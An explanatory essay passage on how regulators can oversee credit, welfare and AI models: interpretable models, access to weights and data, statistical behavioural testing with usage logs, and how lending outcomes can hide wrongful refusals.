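If builders had to use simpler models, as Rudin proposes, a supervisor could read a model to learn how it behaves instead of depending on the builder's tests. The proposal is strongest for credit, welfare and criminal justice, where a readable model is often almost as accurate and a wrong decision can do serious harm. Even there, the supervisor needs some of the builder's data, as Amsterdam discovered with its 15-variable model. The requirement would also rule out language models, so a supervisor who isn't prepared to ban them needs another approach.

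Casper and colleagues would give supervisors wider access. The best argument for this is that supervisors could then test the builder's claims instead of taking them on trust. But they would need the skill to use that access, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think that training supervisors to assess explanations will be hard, since even models designed to be readable can be difficult to understand. An office with two analysts might learn more from a good set of internal test results than from the weights. Anthropic's blind audit is not a reason to ask for the weights alone, because every team that had the weights also had the training data.

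Evidence about behaviour is the only thing a supervisor can demand for every model, readable or not. If she tests 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures, she can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. The calculation also works only if the 3,000 cases resemble the questions people really ask. The builder's usage logs are the best way to find that out, so she needs access to them even if she never looks inside the model.

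Outcomes can mislead a supervisor too. A lender finds out whether the people it accepted repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If a model wrongly refuses self-employed applicants whose two income records disagree, the repayment figures may still look excellent, because those applicants never appear in them. The supervisor could find the mistake by running the model on invented applicants, or by requiring the lender to accept a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. The lender would lose money on some of those loans, so it is unlikely to accept such a sample unless she demands it.
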